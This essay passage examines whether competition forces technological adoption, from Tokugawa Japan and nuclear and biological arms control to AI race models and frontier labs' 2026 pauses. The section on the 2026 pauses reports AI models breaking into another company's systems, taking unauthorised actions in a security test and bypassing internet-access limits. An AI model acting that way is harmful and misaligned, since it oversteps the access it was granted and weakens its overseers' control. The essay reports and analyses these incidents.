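China and Siam differed in what they did next. The Qing court built modern arsenals and shipyards in the 1860s, but left much of the work to provincial governors, who paid for and controlled their own forces. It kept the old examinations for officials until 1905. Japan defeated China in 1895 and took Taiwan, and the dynasty fell in 1912. King Chulalongkorn of Siam set up Western-style ministries in 1892 and introduced conscription in 1905, but he kept the monarchy's power and built little industry. Siam gave up Laos and other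 lands to France and four Malay states to Britain. It kept its independence, partly because Britain and France agreed in 1896 to leave the central part of the country as a buffer between their colonies.

The differences between Japan, China and Siam may not all reflect choice. China's government was fighting the Taiping rebellion, a civil war that killed tens of millions of people, while Japan was negotiating with Perry. Siam, unlike Japan, had a colonial power on its land border. Still, competition allowed more than one response. Siam survived without industrialising as Japan did, by giving up territory, and its rulers kept more of the old political order than Japan's did.

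Faster reform did bring rewards. Western governments gave up their separate courts in Japan in 1899, but kept some legal privileges in Siam until the late 1930s, and Britain and the United States gave up theirs in China only in 1943. Competition seems to have left Japan, Siam and China free to choose among several programmes of reform, while putting slower reformers at a disadvantage.

### How far Japan can stand for other countries

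Japan shows that a large society can let its weapons stagnate for two centuries and survive. It does not show how often this happens, because it is a single case, and one known largely for being unusual. Internal peace, a sea barrier and distance from rivals all protected Japan at the same time, so we cannot tell from its history alone which of them it needed.

*No True Scotland*, an essay on surprising differences between premodern technologies, argues that such cases should persuade us that more paths are workable than we would naively assume. It also asks how much they can tell us about the modern era. One reason for caution is that weapons became obsolete much faster in the modern era. A matchlock was still serviceable a century after its introduction, while the rifles Chōshū bought in 1865 were out of date within about ten years. A country that fell behind in the later period would have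 had far less time to recover.

Korea's history shows that a sea barrier was not essential to holding back if the strongest neighbour had no wish to attack. Korea shares a land border with China, and Manchu armies invaded it in 1627 and again in 1636. After it submitted, the Qing left it largely alone, and it kept almost all Westerners out for longer than Japan did. It drove off a French expedition in 1866 and an American one in 1871. In 1876 Japan sent warships and forced Korea to open under a treaty much like those Japan itself had signed in the 1850s.

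## Whether rivals can agree to hold back together

A lord in Tokugawa Japan could leave his castle walls unrepaired because the shogun would punish any neighbour who rearmed. Independent governments have no such enforcer, so if they agree to hold back, they must enforce the agreement themselves, usually by threatening to adopt the technology as soon as anyone else does. Whether the threat works depends on how much each government values the future and how soon it would notice cheating.

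### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two states could each build a new weapon. In any year, each gets 3 if neither builds it and 1 if both do. If only one builds it, the builder gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each state does better in that year by building, whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other builds. Like the fish farmers on Alexander's lake, both states end up worse off than if they had all held back, with 1 each instead of 3.

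If the same two states face this choice every year, each can promise to comply for as long as the other does, and to build for ever once it sees the other building. Let δ be the weight that a state gives to next year compared with this one. Complying for ever is then worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ 0.5.

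Most governments probably care about next year at least half as much as this one, so two rivals can in principle hold back together without any authority above them. But both states building is also a stable outcome of the same game, because neither state, however patient, has a reason to stop if it expects the other to build.

Now suppose that cheating stays hidden for five years. The cheater gains 2 a year until its rival finds out and loses 2 a year afterwards, compared with complying. It will therefore comply only if the years after discovery carry at least half the total weight. Those years carry a share of δ^5, and so

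δ^5 ≥ 0.5, which gives δ ≥ 0.87.

Not every leader is that patient. A leader who has a 20 per cent chance of losing office each year, and who does not care what happens after she leaves, gives next year a weight of at most 0.8. She would keep an agreement if cheating took three years to detect (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51), but not if it took four (0.8^4 ≈ 0.41). A government can do little to make a rival's leaders more patient, but it can ask for inspections, which reveal cheating sooner.

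Inspections help only if the others can still respond to what inspectors find. If a cheater's head start were so large that it would keep getting 3 or more a year after discovery, it would not comply however patient it was. Inspections may also reveal too much. Dafoe describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which a state has to show its rivals enough to reassure them without helping them attack. A rival might be reassured to learn how many mobile missiles a country has, for example, but could target them if it learned where they were.

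### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Four countries had tested nuclear weapons at the time of his remark. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it does. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

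Kennedy wanted support for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to stress the danger. But many more governments were interested in nuclear weapons than ever built them. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas for the legal website Verfassungsblog, puts the number of nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered at roughly 31 to 38. States abandoned most of these programmes.

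The best-known measure against the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It recognises five nuclear powers. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the members' nuclear material. It aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of weapon-ready plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. Detection that quick would make cheating unattractive even to an impatient government.

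Iraq evaded international inspectors by working at undeclared sites, and they learned how advanced its nuclear weapons program was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Since 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency has offered a stricter agreement that gives inspectors access to undeclared sites, but governments can decline to sign it.

Much of what kept the number of nuclear-armed states down was outside the treaty. In the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn some of its troops from South Korea, South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials threatened to reconsider the whole alliance, and in 1976 South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The American guarantee gave South Korea an added reason to comply, because it could lose that protection if it cheated. In the simple game, the only punishment for building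 weapons is that the other side builds them too.

Countries without such a guarantee have behaved less uniformly. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all had powerful enemies and no ally they fully trusted to defend them, and all three built nuclear weapons. Sweden also belonged to no alliance, but it abandoned an advanced weapons programme in the 1960s. Ukraine gave up its Soviet warheads in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, so a government that receives a similar offer today has less reason to accept it.

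The five recognised powers also kept their own weapons, so this is a poor example of rivals holding back together. They mostly agreed to stop other countries from catching up, which suited all five. For everyone else, the arrangement resembles a weak singleton with one task, run by states that exempted themselves from the ban.

### Limits on American and Russian weapons

The United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons through a series of agreements that began in 1972. The last, New START, was signed in 2010 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years.

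The two governments had stopped inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, arguing that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. This is the trade-off that Dafoe describes. Putin promised to respect the limits anyway, and Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both sides said they were still doing so. Each government could check part of that promise on its own by using satellites to count missile silos and submarines, but counting the warheads on a particular missile required inspectors.

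Two rivals can enforce an agreement only while neither fears falling behind a third. Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump did not take up the offer because he wanted a treaty that also covered China. *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that China's arsenal had grown from 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020. The US official in charge of arms control said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate. China refuses to accept limits while it is so far behind the United States and Russia, which have about 4,000 warheads each. Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France.

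The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both governments saw a need to start talks as soon as possible. In late September its spokesman said the talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits. Earlier talks had broken down over other disputes. The United States ended its dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and China did not follow up a 2023 meeting because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan.

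It is unclear how much either side gave up under these treaties. Dafoe argues that once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, more warheads add little to its security. He expects AI to be different, because each advance may keep adding to a country's power. In 2022 he pointed out that China had kept its arsenal below 300 warheads for nearly six decades. China's expansion since then is evidence against his view, unless its leaders have come to doubt that 300 warheads would survive an attack and get past American missile defences. Trump seems to agree with Dafoe that extra warheads add little. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting he said that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons, but that deep cuts would be hard for him to make. If extra warheads are worth so little, the treaties are weak evidence that rivals can give up something valuable. The end of the treaties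 would then be more worrying, because it would mean that rivals can fail to agree even on limits that barely reduce their security.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

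The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. In the worked example, a delay that long would deter only a government that gave next year a weight of at least 0.95.

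Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme and might expose commercial secrets and defensive research. A brewery or vaccine factory has much of the equipment that a weapons plant needs, so an inspector would have to look very closely to tell them apart.

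Nixon's decision fits the suspicion that states give up only what they do not want. His advisers told him that germs act slowly, depend on the weather and could do little for a country that already had nuclear weapons. They also pointed out that biological weapons are cheap, so the United States had an interest in discouraging weaker countries from acquiring them. However, they did not claim that the weapons would fail. American military tests over the Pacific in the 1960s had shown that an aircraft could spread living germs across a very large area.

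The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, yet its leaders decided that biological weapons were worth having. Some of them apparently believed that the Americans were still making theirs in secret. The two superpowers were in similar positions but reached opposite conclusions, so the weapon's usefulness must have depended partly on how each government saw it, as a constructivist would expect. The convention still deserves little credit, because of the two governments it restrained only the one that had already lost interest in the weapons.

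Nearly 190 countries now belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and most of them have no nuclear weapons. A cheap weapon of mass destruction should appeal to some of them, and many have the laboratories to make one, but outsiders have found or seriously suspected programmes in only a few. Revulsion may explain this, or fear that an epidemic would spread back across the border or that a nuclear power would retaliate.

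### Edited embryos

Governments may find it easier to hold back from a civilian technology, such as heritable genome editing, because a rival that takes it up does not directly threaten them. Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

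In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts uses human genetic modification as an example of restraint without explicit coordination. She argues that such modification would make countries more competitive, yet they barely pursue it. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that some 70 countries have laws against creating such babies. No treaty with inspectors and penalties backs those laws.

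Editing human embryos would not have made countries more competitive so far, so no government has yet seen a rival gain an advantage from it. CRISPR breaks both strands of the DNA, and in embryos this can cause large unintended changes, perhaps even the loss of a whole chromosome. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can often avoid it by screening embryos and choosing a healthy one. Height, intelligence and other traits that might interest a government depend on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects. Even if editing had worked perfectly, a country that began in 2018 would not have had edited adults until the late 2030s.

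The ban will be harder to sustain as the method improves. In May 2025 three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Later that year a San Francisco company, Preventive, announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. In 2026 two research teams used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA, to edit human embryos with a precision that Hunt calls unprecedented. A biologist who was not involved told Hunt that she had considered the idea a non-starter six years earlier. Other scientists warned that large obstacles remain.

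NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that tests its editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos. Using edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States, and Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, wants to persuade people to reconsider. Investors became interested as the method grew more reliable, which suggests that its poor quality, along with the ban, had helped hold people back. But Tie would hardly need to campaign openly for permission if the law and the disapproval of other scientists had no force.

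The first violation was also unusually easy to detect because He Jiankui, who wanted recognition, announced it himself. A clinic that wanted only fees would have kept quiet, and the violation would have been hard to detect because a healthy edited child looks like any other.

### Lists of technologies that people declined

These cases are a small selection, and several researchers have looked for more. Maas's essay lists dozens of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons and an early Soviet computer network. It also mentions Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas later commented that his working list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much further analysis.

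Some of the cases in Maas's essay are probably wrong or have other explanations. The essay includes the Tokugawa "firearms ban", which domain records contradict. It attributes the decline of early electric cars to the view that petrol cars were more masculine, though the short range of lead batteries would explain much of it. No target was large enough to require Teller's bomb. Maas notes that governments often stopped projects because of infighting, cost or doubts about whether they would work. He finds only a few cases where concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have been decisive.

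Maas also argues that such lists may be too short. A weapon that nobody built leaves few records, while people remember the failures of arms control. Historians may also assume in hindsight that an abandoned project could never have worked, even if its designers had good reason to think it would.

Grace lists technologies held back specifically by caution or ethics. They include nuclear energy, human cloning and vaccine trials, as well as nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, though she adds that these weapons may just not be useful. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. Her evidence includes penicillin, which nobody was trying to hold back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin's later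 development fits Dafoe's theory better, because Britain and the United States wanted the drug for wounded soldiers, and by 1944 American factories were producing it in bulk.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to collect cases more systematically. It looks for technologies from which someone could have expected to gain a great deal, but which they declined because of harms that would mostly fall on others. That definition excludes inventions nobody wanted. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking colleagues and searching related writing, so they cannot say how often people resist such temptations. Of the cases listed in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, only three have been fully investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Weapons and human genetic engineering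 are listed only as plausible cases.

The three cases investigated in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* involve very large sums. Cooling the planet by geoengineering, for example, has an estimated benefit of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. The essay attributes much of the restraint to social norms, especially where regulators enforce them, and notes that regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. It also notes that norms fail when governments think they can break them in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

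Its main reservation is that nobody knows who would have profited. A cooler planet benefits everyone, including countries that paid nothing for it. A drug company that released a COVID-19 vaccine two months sooner would have saved many lives, but might not have earned much more. However much the world lost, these cases cannot show that people resisted competitive pressure if no competitor could have gained an advantage over the others.

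Nuclear power is a partial exception, because a country that gives it up may pay more for electricity than its rivals do. AI Impacts estimates that such countries forgo between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. Italy, which closed its last reactors after a referendum in 1987, has a GDP of more than $2 trillion, so even the higher figure is less than 0.5 per cent of its GDP. A rich country can bear that loss indefinitely without falling behind in a way its voters would notice.

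### Overcome, or never strong?

On a hopeful reading of this record, states and scientists gave up things they had good reason to want, because treaties, laws and moral disapproval outweighed the pressure to compete. On a sceptical reading, that pressure was never strong in these cases. Nuclear powers did not need the biological weapons they gave up, protected allies did not need nuclear weapons of their own, and nobody yet knows how to gain an advantage by editing embryos.

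Agreements can also change what countries need, which makes the two readings hard to separate. South Korea has less need for nuclear weapons of its own because the United States has promised to defend it. A sceptic would say that South Korea therefore gave up little, but this is true only because the two governments chose to create and maintain their alliance. Cases like this support the view that people regain choice when they change the terms of competition.

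To tell the readings apart, historians would first need to know what people expected to gain when they made their decisions. A general's estimate from before a ban is better evidence than one from afterwards, when he may be explaining away a loss. Historians could then look for cases where the temptation to break an agreement grew while the agreement stayed the same.

Landmines come close to such a test. They are cheap and useful for slowing an invading army, yet more than 160 countries joined a treaty against them after 1997, though the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, with the danger to Russia's neighbours having grown since it invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the treaty. This supports the sceptical reading, because the threat had changed while the mines had not. But Norway, which also borders Russia, decided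 to stay.

South Korea could provide a harder test. It has the industry to build nuclear weapons and a hostile neighbour that already has them, and most South Koreans tell pollsters they want their own. If the country came to doubt the American guarantee and built a bomb within a few years, that would suggest that the alliance, rather than the treaty, had been holding it back. If it still did not build one, that sceptical reading would be hard to defend.

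## How tightly competition binds AI developers and governments

Finland and South Korea decide about weapons beside an armed neighbour. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, worry instead that a rival will release a better model first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how much safety this worry could lead developers to give up.

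### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so more safety always makes a team slower. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

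A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it expects to gain εse/μ. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

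s = μ / (en),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about what its own victory would cause.

Knowing more makes the teams less careful. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take more risks to make up for their weakness. If everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team. With a lead of Δ it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, since any more caution would tempt the second team to cut corners and overtake it. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

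| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. When cutting corners gains a team little (μ = 10) and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster at full enmity is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

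Inspections make agreements between rivals easier to enforce because inspectors can check whether each side is keeping its promises. The teams in this model make no promises, and they race only once, so nobody can reward or punish anyone later. The result about information therefore isn't strong evidence against inspections. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy could prevent teams from building the trust an agreement needs.

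The model also assumes that one winner takes everything, that a disaster harms all teams equally, and that no law or customer penalises a careless team. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, and a customer may leave a company whose system misbehaves. The percentages therefore describe an extreme case and are more useful for showing which conditions matter than for estimating today's risk.

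### Races with more than one round

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game from the researchers Domingos and Han in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5, and the race lasts nine rounds on average. At the end, a company may lose everything it has earned, with a probability that rises with the number of its unsafe choices, up to a maximum p.

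*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares companies that are always safe with companies that are always unsafe. Two safe companies earn 59 each on average. An unsafe company racing against a safe one earns 121.6 if it escapes disaster, so cutting corners pays if

121.6 × (1 − p) > 59, which means p < 0.515.

If the rival is unsafe, a safe company earns only 5.4, while an unsafe one that escapes disaster earns 68. Cutting corners is then the better choice unless p is above about 0.92. Between the two thresholds, each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so two companies that are both safe or both unsafe would stay that way. According to the paper's title, falling behind led players in the experiment to choose unsafe development. A race could therefore become more dangerous just because one company had pulled ahead.

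*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from a complete stop to the maximum. The firms are more likely to slow down together if safety research advances quickly, if the hazard is large and if they care about the distant future. But racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI could at full speed.

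### How close the rivals are

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies. He was explaining why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to stress how small the gaps are. But independent estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. In late 2025 it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by about three months on average.

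The lead also changes hands often. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new flagship model within about three weeks in November and December 2025. After Google's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and postponed other projects so the company could focus on improving ChatGPT. Anthropic released two models on November 9, 2026. On November 18, Google released its fourth Gemini 4 model in about a month and said the model ranked first on an index of coding agents.

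These rapid changes show that the companies compete hard, but also that a company can fall behind and recover. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a team that finishes second cannot catch up. A short delay would matter much more with recursive self-improvement, if a leader could use its AI to improve the next model faster than its rivals could. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If rivals get similar help, the whole field will move faster and the gaps may stay much as they are, but the leader could pull away permanently if the best model gives the most help.

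Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In the race model, such controls could reduce danger by widening the leader's advantage or removing a team. But American companies would remain as close to one another as before, so the controls would reduce danger only if those companies had some other reason not to race each other. The controls might also increase enmity. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

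A slowdown in America might also shrink its lead over China less than expected. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow China too. Chinese companies would have less worth stealing and weaker American models to learn from through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. How much this helps depends on how far Chinese progress relies on copying, since a company that can make its own advances would keep progressing.

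### A promise withdrawn

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a policy on catastrophic risks from its own models. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, no longer contains that promise.

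Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. This is close to what Dafoe calls vicarious selection, since Anthropic changed its policy to prepare for a test it expected but had not yet faced.

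Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could do or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. The first is when it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risks are under control. The first promise resembles the race model's result that a leader takes full precautions only if its lead is large enough. The second might not apply if even one rival is careless.

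Some of Anthropic's other reasons have little to do with rivals. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that was not enough to show that they would help someone make a weapon. The company also cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible", so even a developer without competitors could not have met that standard.

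The old promise was also weaker than it sounded, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They had already thought a pause unlikely. They accept Anthropic's argument about collective action and note that it kept its existing safeguards, but worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

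The change is moderately good evidence that competition binds developers. Anthropic, a company known for its concern about safety, gave up a promise that mattered to its reputation and named its competitors as the main reason. But the promise was about the future, and Anthropic dropped it before it needed to break it. Any company would also rather blame its rivals than its own priorities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulation, but within months Anthropic and OpenAI had both slowed down without it.

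### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, as Fortune (2026) reported. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them particular reason to worry about appearing to fall behind.

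OpenAI went further in late September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training had bypassed limits on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI still had a new product to sell, because it had begun releasing the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks earlier.

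These pauses may not count as holding back. A developer whose agents break into other companies' computers has a faulty product, and pausing gives up no competitive advantage, just as an airline gives up none by grounding a faulty aircraft. The two summer pauses also overlapped so closely that neither company could gain much on the other.

Anthropic's next delay is a better test because no incident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to make the model follow human intentions more reliably. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety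 and security work. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. It adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders cannot check how much the company postponed. Anthropic had told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month and that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It had a legal duty not to mislead them, so the delay was probably real.

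It is too early to tell whether the November delay will push Anthropic out of the leading group, because a model that starts training six weeks late will not reach customers until months after that. An earlier delay reduced the company's lead but did not threaten its survival. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", yet the company still had a record-breaking stock market debut in November.

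A rich developer can evidently withstand delays of weeks, and in one case of about four months. None of the cases shows that it could withstand stopping for a year while its rivals continued, or that a company with less money could withstand even the shorter delays.

### Attempts to slow the field together

In July 2026 employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders among the signatories, along with senior staff at OpenAI. The letter asked for the means to slow down later, so signatories did not have to support an immediate slowdown.

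In September, Amodei asked for more in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek agreement with others, including China. He also wanted to keep the chip controls. Altman agreed that frontier development needed to be paced and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's endorsed the whole plan.

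Even if AI companies all want to slow down, they may need the government's help to do it together, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei calling some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". British law once had the opposite effect on electricity suppliers, stopping them from competing when several of them might have gained by it.

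Evaluators could make it easier to check whether companies keep such an agreement, if they have enough access. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, his review of Amodei's later essay, that companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws to enforce a slower pace, with developers waiting 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, with an exemption for safety research. The difference roughly indicates how much longer Amodei thinks a developer can wait when its rivals must wait too, though he calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

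Amodei also argues that competition can spread good practices. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in it. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted safety policies after Anthropic did, which is some evidence for his view. But Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field as well as giving a company more influence over others. Thezvi objects that the safety practices that spread don't justify the extra speed if they are still far from adequate.

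Critics of regulation fear that it would shut out newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that large developers with many lawyers would write the rules to suit themselves. He also thinks Amodei says too little about who would restrain the regulator.

So far, governments have put no limit on the pace of development. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force. Three days earlier Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A signatory can be more open about its safety practices, but it has no assurance that its rivals would slow down if it did.

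### Washington and Beijing

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement that calls the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, Trump's preferred term, and a Chinese statement that calls them the "AI Dialogue". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the talks should help each side avoid misunderstandings and learn how the other tests advanced models before release.

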